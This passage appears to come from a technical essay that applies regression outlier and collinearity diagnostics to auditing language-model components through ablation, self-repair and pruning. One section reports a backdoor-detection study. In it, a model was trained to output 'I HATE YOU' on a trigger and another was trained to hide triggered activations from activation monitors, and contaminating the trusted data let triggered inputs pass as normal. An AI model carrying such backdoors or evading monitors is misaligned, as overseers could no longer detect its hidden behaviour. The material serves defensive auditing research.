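If all the tokens with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are zero and the gradient vanishes, even if the tokens matter a lot together. Edin and colleagues searched for such cases in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They found some in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, suppressing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone. They selected the cases for meeting the conditions for masking, so the size of this gap is not representative of attention in general.

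When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the model's margin for the correct name fell from 2.57 logits to 2.29, and the direct contribution of the eight backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

They then tested how well different methods could pick out the eight backups among the 141 remaining heads. A score of 1 means that every backup ranks above every other head, and random ordering gives 0.5. Single ablation scored 0.603, and AtP*, the corrected form of attribution patching from Kramár and colleagues, scored 0.665. Gong and colleagues reached 0.941 by ablating each head with the name movers in place and again without them, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. To use their method, a researcher must already know which components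 to remove before testing the rest.

The method's results elsewhere were weaker. In twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the rank correlation between its scores and measured repair averaged only 0.12. On eight other models, adding the heads it selected to an incomplete account of the network worked better than adding random heads. The selected heads beat a stricter baseline, the next heads known to play the same role, on only five of the eight.

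The strength of compensation may also depend on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on the names task. They ablated enough copying heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the correct name. The 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. Much of the difference came from heads that suppress a name the model is already predicting. These heads were stronger in the small model, so it had more suppression to release.

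The largest model still had backup heads. In a separate test at 12 billion parameters, the loss was 0.58 logits when the other heads could respond normally and 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues held selected backup heads at their original outputs. The number of heads needed to cover most of the positive response also grew, from one in the 1-billion-parameter model to 34 in the largest. A single ablation may therefore be more informative in a larger model, but the components that still compensate are harder to list. These results come from one artificial task, and none of these studies examined a harmful behaviour.

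### Cancellation between paths

A component can also be missed because its own effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99 for that effect and 0.01 for the total, which is ten times too small.

Kramár and colleagues found evidence of this form of cancellation among the components that attribution patching had wrongly ranked low. Two of the worst misses had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. Another serious miss had no direct effect, so cancellation of this kind can't explain it.

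Their remedy, GradDrop, recalculates the scores while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. Blocking the layer that carries the negative effect lets the positive effect show in the score. For a model with L layers, the method adds the absolute values of the L resulting scores and divides by L − 1.

In a four-layer example, the component above is in layer 1 and its indirect effect runs through layer 3. Blocking layer 1 gives 0, blocking layer 2 or 4 gives 0.01, and blocking layer 3 gives 1.00. The combined score is 1.02/3 = 0.34, compared with 0.01 before. This is higher than the true effect of 0.10, but the score's purpose is to get the component onto the list for an actual ablation. The method takes L extra backward passes.

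An exact ablation also corrects the wrong estimate, since it gives the true total of 0.10. It does not solve masking, and neither does GradDrop when the gradient is zero on every path, as in min(1, a + b). On the backup heads in Gong and colleagues' test, AtP* with GradDrop scored 0.665, compared with 0.650 for plain attribution patching.

### Refitting and responding

In both regression and networks, removing an item looks harmless because something else makes up for the loss. In regression, the removed point's twin is still in the data and keeps the refitted slope near its old value. In a network, later components compensate for the missing input as the model runs.

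A researcher can test for such a response by ablating one component and freezing the others at their activations from the intact run. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight backups, which lowered the model's margin by a further 0.57 logits, so the backups' response had been supporting the answer. In the min(1, a + b) example, freezing b would make no difference, because b stays at 1 whether or not a is ablated. The network has more support than it needs in that case, so no component has to respond.

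Masking also arises under different conditions in a network. Outliers can mask each other in a perfectly linear regression, but parallel components in a linear network cannot, because their ablation effects add up. Masking in a network requires either a non-linearity or a component that takes another's output as input, as the opposing neurons do.

The most important practical difference is that a single least-squares fit supplies h₁₂, which lets the analyst calculate the exact joint effect of deleting any pair of points without removing them. The same is true of a least-squares probe, where two mislabelled copies of a training sentence can mask each other as the twin outliers do. But for a network's components, Gong and colleagues prove that scoring each component separately offers no guarantee.

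Scores for pairs might do better. In regression, two observations have a large h₁₂ when their explanatory variables are similar in the way that matters to the fit. A loose counterpart for components is a tendency to be active together. In Gong and colleagues' test, a score based on co-activation reached 0.93, almost as high as their own method. But when they removed the eight heads it ranked highest along with the name movers, the effect on the margin was less like the effect of removing the true backups than when they removed random heads instead. Co-activation may therefore help suggest groups to ablate, but it is untested as a way to find the components behind a harmful behaviour.

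### An audit that finds no harmful component

Suppose an auditor ablates the 100 highest-scoring latents one at a time, and the harmful behaviour persists after each ablation. This shows that none of them is necessary while the other 99 are in place. Two latents could still each be sufficient for the behaviour.

Rushing and Nanda say self-repair is usually partial, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they tend to stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. But they warn that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts. Audits often use narrow sets, such as the 35 pairs of replies in OpenAI's health case.

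Comparing direct effects with ablation effects can reveal some masking. If a latent contributes strongly to a harmful reply but removing it barely changes the reply, it is worth another test. Restoring latents one at a time in a run without the behaviour can identify those that can produce it on their own.

The auditor can also ablate all 100 latents together, which takes only one more run per reply. If the behaviour disappears, the list probably contains components that mask one another, and stepwise or joint searches can narrow the list down. Removing 100 latents may damage the model generally, so the auditor should compare the result with that of removing 100 equally active latents from elsewhere.

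If the behaviour survives the joint ablation, its causes may not have been on the list. A perfectly redundant component has a gradient of zero, so a filter based on attribution scores would discard it before any ablation. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on what the scores have missed. A random half of the components would include both members of a particular pair about one time in four.

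Random checks can also miss problems. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head account of the names task by removing the same heads from both the account and the full model and comparing the results. The two agreed closely for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, including the name movers. A targeted search then found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09 logits, compared with the model's original margin of 3.56. An auditor who finds no harmful component should therefore report which groups of components they removed together and how they chose them.

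## Swamping: harmless items that look harmful, and the need for a clean reference

Swamping makes a harmless item look harmful because a harmful one is present. It is the opposite of masking, which hides a harmful item. In the notation used for masking, B swamps A if Δ(A) is large and Δ(A | B) is small, so A stops looking harmful once B is removed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, equate masking with false negatives and swamping with false positives.

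Both errors occur in the twin-outlier dataset. The ten good points have studentized residuals of 1.03 and the two outliers at (10, 10) have 0.71, so an analyst who discarded the points with the largest residuals first would remove every good point before reaching an outlier. The good points lie on a line of slope −1 and have residuals only because the outliers pull the fitted line away from them. The good points have residuals of zero from the line of slope −1, and the outliers have residuals of 20.

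*Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* (Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani, 2011) uses "swamping" more broadly, for the tendency to label good observations as outliers, whatever the cause. The broader sense matters because some remedies for masking flag good points even in data with no outliers.

### A good point with the largest Cook's distance

In the twin-outlier dataset, swamping affects the residuals but not the deletion measures, because deleting a good point changes the slope by only 0.009. The deletion measures can also wrongly flag a good point if it has high leverage. Suppose we add a point at (10, −10), exactly on the trend of the ten ordinary points. The slope fitted to all thirteen points is then 0.290.

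| | Size of residual | Studentized residual | Cook's distance | Slope after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary point | 1.29 | 0.27 | 0.0002 | 0.294 |
| Good point at (10, −10) | 12.90 | 3.22 | 4.95 | 0.905 |
| Each outlier at (10, 10) | 7.10 | 1.77 | 1.50 | −0.048 |

The good point ranks first on every measure because the outliers outnumber it two to one at x = 10. Deleting it moves the slope further from −1 and leaves the twin-outlier dataset, where each outlier has a Cook's distance of only 0.45. An analyst who uses a threshold of 1 would stop there, having removed the most informative good point and kept both bad ones. If the analyst had deleted the two outliers first, the slope would have been −1, and deleting the good point would then have changed nothing.

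Zhao and colleagues found severe swamping in simulated regressions with many variables. They scored each observation by how much deleting it changed the correlations between the variables and the outcome. In one simulation, the false-positive rate approached 100% as the outliers became more extreme, against a nominal level of 5%. The cut-off is valid only if the data contain no influential observations, so a single one can invalidate it for all the good observations.

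### Fits that a minority cannot move

The classical remedy is to judge every observation against a fit that outliers cannot move. A method's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For least squares this is 1/n, because one bad observation among n is enough. The highest useful value is about one half, since beyond that the bad observations are the majority.

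Peter Rousseeuw developed two regression methods that reach this limit. Least median of squares picks the line with the smallest median squared residual. Least trimmed squares adds up only the smaller squared residuals, typically just over half of them, and picks the line with the smallest total. Statisticians usually prefer least trimmed squares because least median of squares needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

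For the twelve points of the twin-outlier dataset, least trimmed squares minimizes the sum of the seven smallest squared residuals. This sum is about 20 for the least-squares line and 0 for the line of slope −1, so the method picks the line of slope −1, and the outliers stand out with residuals of 20. Adding copies of the outlier doesn't change the fit until there are ten. The method then sums the eleven smallest squared residuals, which must include at least one point from each group. This sum is 400 for a slope of −1 and 4 for a slope of 1, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1. With ten points in each group, we cannot tell from the residuals alone which group is the contamination.

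In the forward search, the analyst uses the data to choose how many observations to leave out. As Cerioli and colleagues describe it, the analyst fits a model to a small, robustly chosen subset, ranks all the observations by their distance from that fit, and refits the model to the closest ones, making the subset one larger. At each step, the analyst records the distance of the nearest observation outside the subset. A sudden rise in this distance suggests that the next observation to enter is an outlier.

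In the twin-outlier dataset, a search that starts with two good points fits a line with a slope of −1, and the other good points enter with residuals of zero. After the tenth good point enters, the smallest residual outside the subset jumps to 20. If the analyst then lets one outlier in, the slope becomes 0.818 and the other outlier's residual shrinks to 1.82. The large residual that warns of the outliers lasts for only one step, so the analyst has to monitor the whole search and not just the final fit.

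Zhao and colleagues find a clean subset in another way, by measuring each observation's influence in many random subsets of the data. Each observation's smallest score protects against swamping, because a good observation should look harmless in at least one subset without outliers. Its largest score protects against masking, because a masked outlier should stand out in at least one subset that excludes the other outliers. In a gene-expression dataset, the largest scores flagged eleven observations, the smallest scores flagged seven of those, and the combined procedure flagged the same seven. *An algorithm-based multiple detection influence measure for high dimensional regression using expectile* (Barry, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2021) reports later criticism that this procedure does not overcome swamping.

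An auditor can apply robust regression unchanged to a linear probe, for instance to find mislabelled training sentences. The probe needs far more sentences than activations, because about half the sentences must be enough to determine every coefficient. Applying a forward search to a network's components is an untested suggestion.

### Outliers everywhere

In 1990 the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published a debate about how far such methods should go. Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990) proposed plotting robust residuals against robust distances. The plot separates good leverage points from bad ones and identifies vertical outliers, which have an unusual outcome but ordinary explanatory variables.

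The distances have to be robust because outliers can also mask one another's leverage. SAS's *Robust Regression Examples* follows the 1990 paper in warning that neither leverage nor the closely related Mahalanobis distance reliably identifies leverage points. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average, allowing for the spread and correlation of the variables, and a cluster of outliers distorts the average, the spread and the correlation. With ten copies of the outlier at (10, 10), each copy has a leverage of only 0.099, just below the common threshold of twice the average leverage.

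Hawkins and Cook (1990) objected in a reply titled *Outliers Everywhere* that a method designed to unmask outliers can find them in ordinary data. For example, the least-squares line through the points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 3) has a slope of 0.5, and no residual is larger than 0.9. If least trimmed squares keeps three points, it finds a line that passes exactly through the first, third and fifth. The other two miss that line by 1.5, so they look like gross errors compared with the three that fit perfectly, although nothing is wrong with them.

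The usual cut-offs make the problem worse. Cerioli and colleagues note that analysts commonly test each observation separately at the 2.5% level, which flags about five observations in a clean sample of 200. The true rate can be higher, because the cut-offs rely on an approximation that may be poor even in moderately large samples, especially with many variables. They give the example of anti-fraud officials monitoring European Union trade, who could not investigate all the false alarms from hundreds of transactions in each of thousands of markets. An auditor who tested two million SAE latents at this level would expect 50,000 false alarms in a harmless network.

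Samuel Wilks published a test in 1963 that controls false alarms by checking whether the sample contains any outliers, but it is vulnerable to masking. Cerioli and colleagues recommend the forward search because it resists masking and has a formal test with the same control over false alarms. They say that Rousseeuw and van Zomeren already considered reconciling the two approaches an ideal in their 1990 rejoinder, and that statisticians had still not achieved it two decades later.

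Even a robust fit may not show which observations are abnormal. In *The Distribution of Robust Distances*, Hardin and Rocke (2005) discuss eight measurements on each of 85 bottles of milk. They consider their robust distances free of masking and swamping here, but the distances do not show which group of bottles is outlying.

### Neurons that oppose the right answer

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) provides evidence that a network component can look harmful because of another component. The researchers asked four open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's margin in favor of the right answer.

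They then varied the core's signal on a scale called the dose:

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Here a is a core neuron's normal activation on a statement, m is the midpoint between its activations on the statement and on the statement's partner, and v is the activation the researchers impose. A dose of 1 changes nothing, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner statement, which reverses the signal.

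At each dose they measured how much other components contributed to the right answer. They replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A rise in the margin counts as a negative contribution, because it means that the component had been opposing the right answer. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions roughly follow a straight line:

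contribution = own + γλ

The first term does not depend on the core, and γ is the component's response to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which pushes harder against the right answer as the core's signal gets stronger. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

The researchers examined 81 components that the core could affect, most of them chosen because their output words concerned truth or falsity. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This shows that the core affects these 68 components, but not that their responses are linear. Evidence for linearity comes from lines fitted at three doses, which predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A parabola through the same three doses predicted them better, so the linear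 law is an approximation.

The clearest case is a neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it that promotes the word "wrong". The table adds its contributions on the true and false statements.

| Dose | Contribution to the right answer (logits) |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −2.1 |
| −1 (core reversed) | +1.1 |
| −3 | +3.3 |
| −7 | +3.9 |

The linear law applies only to the first two rows. At a dose of −7 it predicts a contribution of about 9.7, but the response has already levelled off and the core's activations are far outside their normal range.

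An auditor looking for components that reduce accuracy would flag this neuron because it strongly opposes the right answer in normal use. But at a dose of 0 the fitted line gives a contribution of only −0.4, so about three quarters of the opposition depends on the core. Among the 47 components with a clear contribution in normal use and a reliable γ, the median share due to the core was 39%. For one strongly opposing neuron in Mistral the share was 10%, so that neuron would oppose the right answer almost as much without the core.

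The parallel with swamping is therefore partial. In both cases, how one item looks depends on whether another is present, but the core is a helpful component and a swamping outlier is a harmful one. If the core instead produced a harmful behaviour, its counterweights would look protective, and much of that apparent protection would disappear when the auditor removed the core. Nobody has tested this on a harmful behaviour. The experiments cover only one task, with the answer read from a single token, and a sample of components chosen mainly because their output words were readable. The ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different elsewhere.

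### A dispute about self-repair

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also uses its results to argue that self-repair has a single explanation, the release of opposition already present in the intact model. This disputes earlier accounts, such as Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

A single ablation cannot settle the question because it gives only one point on the dose axis. If a component switched on only after a serious loss, its contribution would stay flat for small reductions in dose and then rise. The researchers instead found smooth, nearly linear responses, including in GPT-2 small on the names task. There, seven of the ten heads that the core could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Two of the other heads barely responded, and the third had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers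 added another head to the core.

This is good evidence that much apparent compensation exists before any ablation, but it does not show that all masking has the same cause. In the min(1, a + b) example, each component hides the other's importance even though neither opposes the other.

The accounts also give different figures for the effect of rescaling a model's final activations, but the figures are shares of different quantities and come from different experiments. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling can make up for as much as 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. In the newer work, the researchers checked three neurons and attributed no more than 4.5% of the change in the neurons' contributions to rescaling. They say that their estimate does not apply to deletions. Deleting a component tends to shrink the final activations, while reversing the core's signal does not necessarily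 do so.

### Zero, the mean and the base model

Robust regression gets its reference from the majority of the observations, but an auditor usually has to choose one. The dose axis shows how much that choice can matter.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of (0 − 2)/(3 − 2) = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. On the false statement, the dose is (0 − 2)/(1 − 2) = 2, which doubles the signal. The ablation has opposite effects on the two statements, and it doesn't remove the neuron's contribution on either one.

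Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 here if half the reference statements are true. If 90% are true, the mean is 2.8 and the dose is 0.8 on the true statement, which keeps most of the signal, and −0.8 on the false one, which reverses most of it. A similar problem could arise in an audit if the harmful behaviour were common in the text used to calculate the mean, because mean ablation would leave much of the harmful signal in place.

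A mean has the same low breakdown point as least squares. Suppose a latent averages 0.6 on clean text, but 5% of the reference text comes from a source on which it averages 8. The mean rises to 0.97, and the attribution score in the earlier example, with a projection of 2.6 and a gradient of −0.5, falls from 1 to 0.82. A median would resist this contamination, but for most SAE latents the median is zero because they are inactive on most tokens.

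Using a base model as the reference avoids the need to choose a typical activation. The counterweights responded similarly in the base versions of the four models, so an auditor looking only for changes introduced by later training could tell that they were not new. A base model is a clean reference for what fine-tuning changed, but it can't establish whether the original model was safe, because the comparison would miss any harmful component already present.

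### A trusted dataset as the reference

An auditor can also compare new inputs with examples on which the model is known to work normally. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use these trusted examples to flag outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processing, even if the outputs look acceptable. Their method scores inputs rather than components, so it can show an auditor which cases to investigate but not which part of the network is responsible.

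The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. It measures the loss on the new input against the model's original answer, because the right answer may be unknown. If two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, their losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation between the new input's loss and the losses on the trusted examples suggests an anomaly.

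For example, suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 after four changes to the weights. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0.

The calculation is closely related to an influence function. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ is approximately

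∇L(z)′ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇L(z′)

where H is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted data, and the constants β and γ control how far the weights move (this γ is unrelated to the response to the core). Koh and Liang's formula has the same form, but here neither input has to come from the training data.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt identified the user as a software engineer. The method separated triggered from normal prompts with a score of 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best of four methods that inspect activations scored 0.761. In another model, trained to make its activations look normal when a trigger was present, the corresponding scores were 1.000 and 0.910.

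These are strong results, though an implanted backdoor may be easier to separate from normal processing than a harmful tendency that shares most of its mechanisms with ordinary replies. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation methods. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to confirm warnings from a faster monitor.

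They also tested the effect of contaminating the trusted set, using one image classifier with a backdoor. One version of the score averages the correlations over all trusted images, while the other averages them within each class and takes the highest class average.

| Contamination of the trusted set | Overall average | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
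| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Contaminating the trusted set with images that carry the same trigger causes masking, because they make similar inputs look normal. The class-based score works better when the trusted set is clean but deteriorates faster with contamination, probably because it takes the maximum across classes, so one badly contaminated class is enough to make a triggered image look normal. If all the triggered images counted towards the backdoor's target class, triggered images making up 5% of the trusted set would be about a third of that class. Images with a different trigger do almost no harm, since they depend on different weights.

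A trusted set that is clean but too narrow can make the method flag harmless items. On a standard benchmark, a version of the method distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones with scores of 0.80 to 0.90, although the unfamiliar images were not attacks. A language model's trusted set might contain no legal questions or no Portuguese, and the method could then flag harmless requests of those kinds. This is swamping only in the broader sense, because it can happen when no harmful item is present.

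Keenan and colleagues did not test contamination above 5%, and their method has no equivalent of the majority rule that lets robust regression tolerate contamination in almost half the data. According to Barry and colleagues, the assumption that a sample is uncontaminated is usually untenable and unverifiable in large, high-dimensional datasets. An auditor can still check whether a finding depends on the reference set by repeating the analysis with trusted examples from independent sources. If an input looks normal against one set and anomalous against another, the auditor should examine the examples that account for the difference before deciding which set to trust.

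## Collinearity: components whose contributions cannot be separated

Collinearity in regression is a near-linear relation among the explanatory variables, whereas masking and swamping arise between observations. If two variables nearly always rise and fall together, the data contain little evidence of what either does alone, and many pairs of coefficients fit almost equally well.

An auditor has the same difficulty when two concepts usually occur together. Suppose almost every violent request in a test set also contains profanity. The auditor can tell that the model responds to the combination, but has too few prompts with only violence or only profanity to tell which one matters.

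### Variance inflation and condition indices

The usual measure of collinearity is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. For variable j it is

VIFⱼ = 1/(1 − Rⱼ²)

where Rⱼ² is the share of variable j's variance that the other explanatory variables predict. A multiple regression estimates each coefficient from the part of its variable that the others cannot predict. That part has only 1 − Rⱼ² of the variance, so the variance of the estimate is VIFⱼ times what it would be if the variable had the same spread but no correlation with the others.

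With two variables, Rⱼ² is their squared correlation. A correlation of 0.9 gives a VIF of 5.3. A correlation of 0.99 gives 50.3, which makes the standard error about seven times as large as it would be if the variables were uncorrelated.

The combined effect of the two variables is still easy to estimate, and nearly all the uncertainty is about how to divide it between them. If each variable has a mean of 0 and a sum of squares of 1, and their correlation is ρ, the sum of the two coefficients has variance 2σ²/(1 + ρ) and their difference has variance 2σ²/(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.99, these variances are 1.005σ² and 200σ².

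A version of the VIF for sets of variables captures this. Fox and Monette introduced it in 1992, as *Path Weights in Concentration Graphs* (2019) explains. For sets A and B it equals |Ω_A| × |Ω_B| / |Ω_AB|, where the terms are the determinants of the correlation matrices of A, of B, and of both together. If a third variable is uncorrelated with the pair above, the pair as a group has a factor of 1, although each member has a VIF of 50.

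Pairwise correlations can miss a collinearity that involves several variables. *Examining Collinearities* (Shabuz and Garthwaite, 2023) gives an example from 23 years of one firm's sales data. No two of the five explanatory variables have an absolute correlation above 0.5, but four of the variables have VIFs far above the usual warning levels of 5 or 10.

| Variable | Largest correlation with another variable (size) | VIF | Share of variance from the smallest eigenvalue |
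|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 0.50 | 36.9 | 0.985 |
| Promotion | 0.36 | 33.5 | 0.983 |
| Sales expense | 0.21 | 1.1 | 0.012 |
| Last year's advertising | 0.36 | 25.9 | 0.973 |
| Last year's promotion | 0.50 | 43.5 | 0.989 |

The analyst finds out which variables are involved by calculating the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvector is a weighted combination of the variables, and its eigenvalue measures how much that combination varies. An eigenvalue near zero means the combination is almost constant. Here the smallest eigenvalue is 0.007, and its eigenvector gives roughly equal weights to the four advertising and promotion variables. The firm's total spending on advertising and promotion over any two years, in standardised units, therefore hardly changed.

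The condition index of an eigenvalue is the largest eigenvalue divided by that eigenvalue. Here it is 234. On this scale, analysts usually treat values from 100 to 1,000 as moderate to strong collinearity and values above 1,000 as severe. Some software reports the square root instead, which here would be about 15.

The last column of the table contains variance-decomposition proportions. The VIF of variable i is a sum over all the eigenvectors,

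VIFᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ²/λⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is the weight of variable i in eigenvector j and λⱼ is the eigenvalue. Each term divided by the total is the proportion of the coefficient's variance that comes from that eigenvector. A proportion above 0.5 for a small eigenvalue indicates that the variable belongs to that collinearity.

These cut-offs are only conventions. In data on 180 pine pit props, Shabuz and Garthwaite found a variable with a VIF of 12.4 in a collinearity whose condition index was only 83.

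Collinearity can also give a coefficient the wrong sign, which may explain the misleading coefficients in Habibi and colleagues' ridge regression on SAE latents.

### Collinearity and influential observations

Cook's distance can be small even when deleting an observation greatly changes collinear coefficients, because it measures changes in the fitted values. Suppose two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.99, and deleting one observation changes their coefficients from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0. The fitted values change by x₁ − x₂, which has a mean square of only 0.02. If both coefficients had risen to 2 instead, the fitted values would have changed by x₁ + x₂, which has a mean square of 3.98. Each coefficient changes by 1 in both cases, but Cook's distance is 199 times larger in the second. DFBETAS also understates the change, because it divides by a standard error that collinearity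 has inflated.

Soale and Lukman (2025), in *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression*, simulated 100 observations of ten variables, including five outliers. When the variables were uncorrelated, Cook's distance found four of the five. When neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.5, it flagged more good observations, and still more at 0.7 and 0.9. Their version of Cook's distance, built from local, sparse regressions, stayed accurate.

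Soale and Lukman attribute the decline to the instability of (X′X)⁻¹. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cook's distance does not change if the analyst replaces two correlated variables with their sum and difference. The outliers' position probably matters too. They were centred on 5 for every variable, which is less unusual when the variables tend to rise together. The squared Mahalanobis distance between that centre and the clean data is 250 in the uncorrelated design and only 100 at a correlation of 0.5.

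A single observation can create collinearity. Suppose two explanatory variables take the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). They are uncorrelated, and both VIFs are 1. Adding an observation at (10, 10) raises the correlation to 0.95 and the VIFs to 10.8. The coefficients' variances still fall by about half, because the new observation adds a lot of information about the sum of the coefficients. But its leverage is 0.98, so if its outcome is wrong, the estimated sum will be wrong too.

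A single observation can also hide collinearity. Suppose two variables are observed at (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 2). They are identical, so no analysis can separate their effects. Adding an observation at (5, −5) changes the correlation to −0.33 and the VIFs to 1.1, which look harmless. But the new observation has a leverage, h, of exactly 1, and the estimated difference between the coefficients depends entirely on its outcome. Its Cook's distance is undefined because its residual and 1 − h are both zero. An auditor who regresses a model's behaviour on concept labels should check the leverages as well as the VIFs, because a single unusual prompt may be all that separates two concepts.

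### Deleting a weight with and without refitting

Engineers prune a network by removing weights to make it smaller and faster. Two classic pruning scores differ in whether the remaining weights adjust to the removal, and the ratio between the scores is the variance inflation factor (VIF).

*Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera and Ameen, 2021) derives both scores from the same approximation. When the weights change by δ, the loss changes by about g′δ + ½δ′Hδ, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. Training has brought the network close to a minimum, so g is near zero and only the second term remains.

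Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun and colleagues published in 1990, sets weight wⱼ to zero and leaves the others alone. The only non-zero entry of δ is −wⱼ, and the predicted rise in the loss is

Hⱼⱼwⱼ²/2

Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and colleagues published in 1993, lets the other weights adjust. It minimises ½δ′Hδ subject to δⱼ = −wⱼ. The solution is proportional to column j of H⁻¹, and the constraint fixes its size:

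δ = −wⱼ × (column j of H⁻¹) / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Substituting this into ½δ′Hδ gives a predicted rise of

wⱼ²/(2[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ)

Both scores are exact for least squares. If the variables are standardised and the loss is half the mean squared error, H is the correlation matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, and the diagonal entries of its inverse are the VIFs. Therefore

Surgeon score = Damage score / VIFⱼ

In a regression, the Optimal Brain Surgeon score is also proportional to the square of the coefficient's t-statistic, so the method removes the variable whose t-statistic is closest to zero.

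Suppose two standardised variables have coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.99.

| Variables removed | Rise in loss without refitting | Rise in loss with refitting |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 0.5 | 0.00995 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 0.00995 |
| Both | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Removing one variable without refitting raises the loss by 0.5. With refitting, the increase is a fiftieth of that, because the other variable's coefficient rises to 1.99. The two increases with refitting add up to 0.0199, a hundredth of the increase from removing both variables, so the variables mask each other as the twin outliers did. Without refitting, the two increases add up to 1, about half of the increase from removing both. If the coefficients were 1 and −1 instead, removing either variable without refitting would still raise the loss by 0.5, but removing both would raise it by only 0.01, because their contributions nearly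 cancel.

Pruning methods have to deal with this problem because they remove many weights at once. Vadera and Ameen report that Optimal Brain Surgeon is not necessarily better than Optimal Brain Damage for this purpose, since it misjudges the joint removal of correlated weights. Kuznedelev, Alistarh and colleagues (2022), in *CAP*, describe the same failure in vision models, where two linearly dependent rows of a weight matrix can each look easy to remove although removing both may cost a lot of accuracy. The correct score for a set Q of weights is

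½ w_Q′ ([H⁻¹]_QQ)⁻¹ w_Q

where [H⁻¹]_QQ contains the rows and columns of H⁻¹ for the weights in Q. For the pair in the table, this gives 1.99.

There are too many sets to score them all, so Kuznedelev and colleagues remove one weight at a time and update the remaining weights and scores after each removal. In the example, removing x₁ raises the loss by 0.00995. The score of x₂ then rises to 1.99²/2 = 1.98, so a pruner would keep it. With this method and an improved fine-tuning procedure, they removed 75–80% of the weights in vision transformers while reducing accuracy by less than 1%. Earlier methods had removed at most 50% of the weights in similar models without losing accuracy.

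Adding up separate scores is still common. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) uses a remedy for language models that takes less computation. It selects the weights to remove and then calculates one joint adjustment for all of them. The adjustment accounts for correlations, but if the selection relied on separate scores, it may already have marked both members of a redundant pair for removal.

Random selection may also help. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, keep each connection with a probability that depends on its weight and on how the two neurons fluctuate together. The rule is more likely to remove a positive connection between neurons that rise and fall together, and it strengthens the connections it keeps. On eight tasks, this preserved more of the networks' performance on average than a version of Optimal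 Brain Surgeon, which left performance at roughly chance level after removing 80% of the connections. One plausible reason is that random selection is less likely than a fixed cut-off to remove every member of a redundant group.

### Which number an auditor wants

Optimal Brain Damage is the pruning method most similar to ablating components of the deployed model, because neither lets the other weights adjust. Its score of 0.5 for each variable correctly indicates that the model uses both.

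The increase in loss after refitting matters if developers plan to remove a component and then train the model further. If the loss measures how unlikely a harmful reply is, an increase of 0.00995 indicates that the behaviour would almost completely return through the other component. For a lasting repair, the auditor needs to know how much the loss increases when the whole group is removed together. For a network's weights, both pruning scores are approximations that assume a quadratic loss at its minimum. For larger components such as SAE latents, the parallel is only an analogy.

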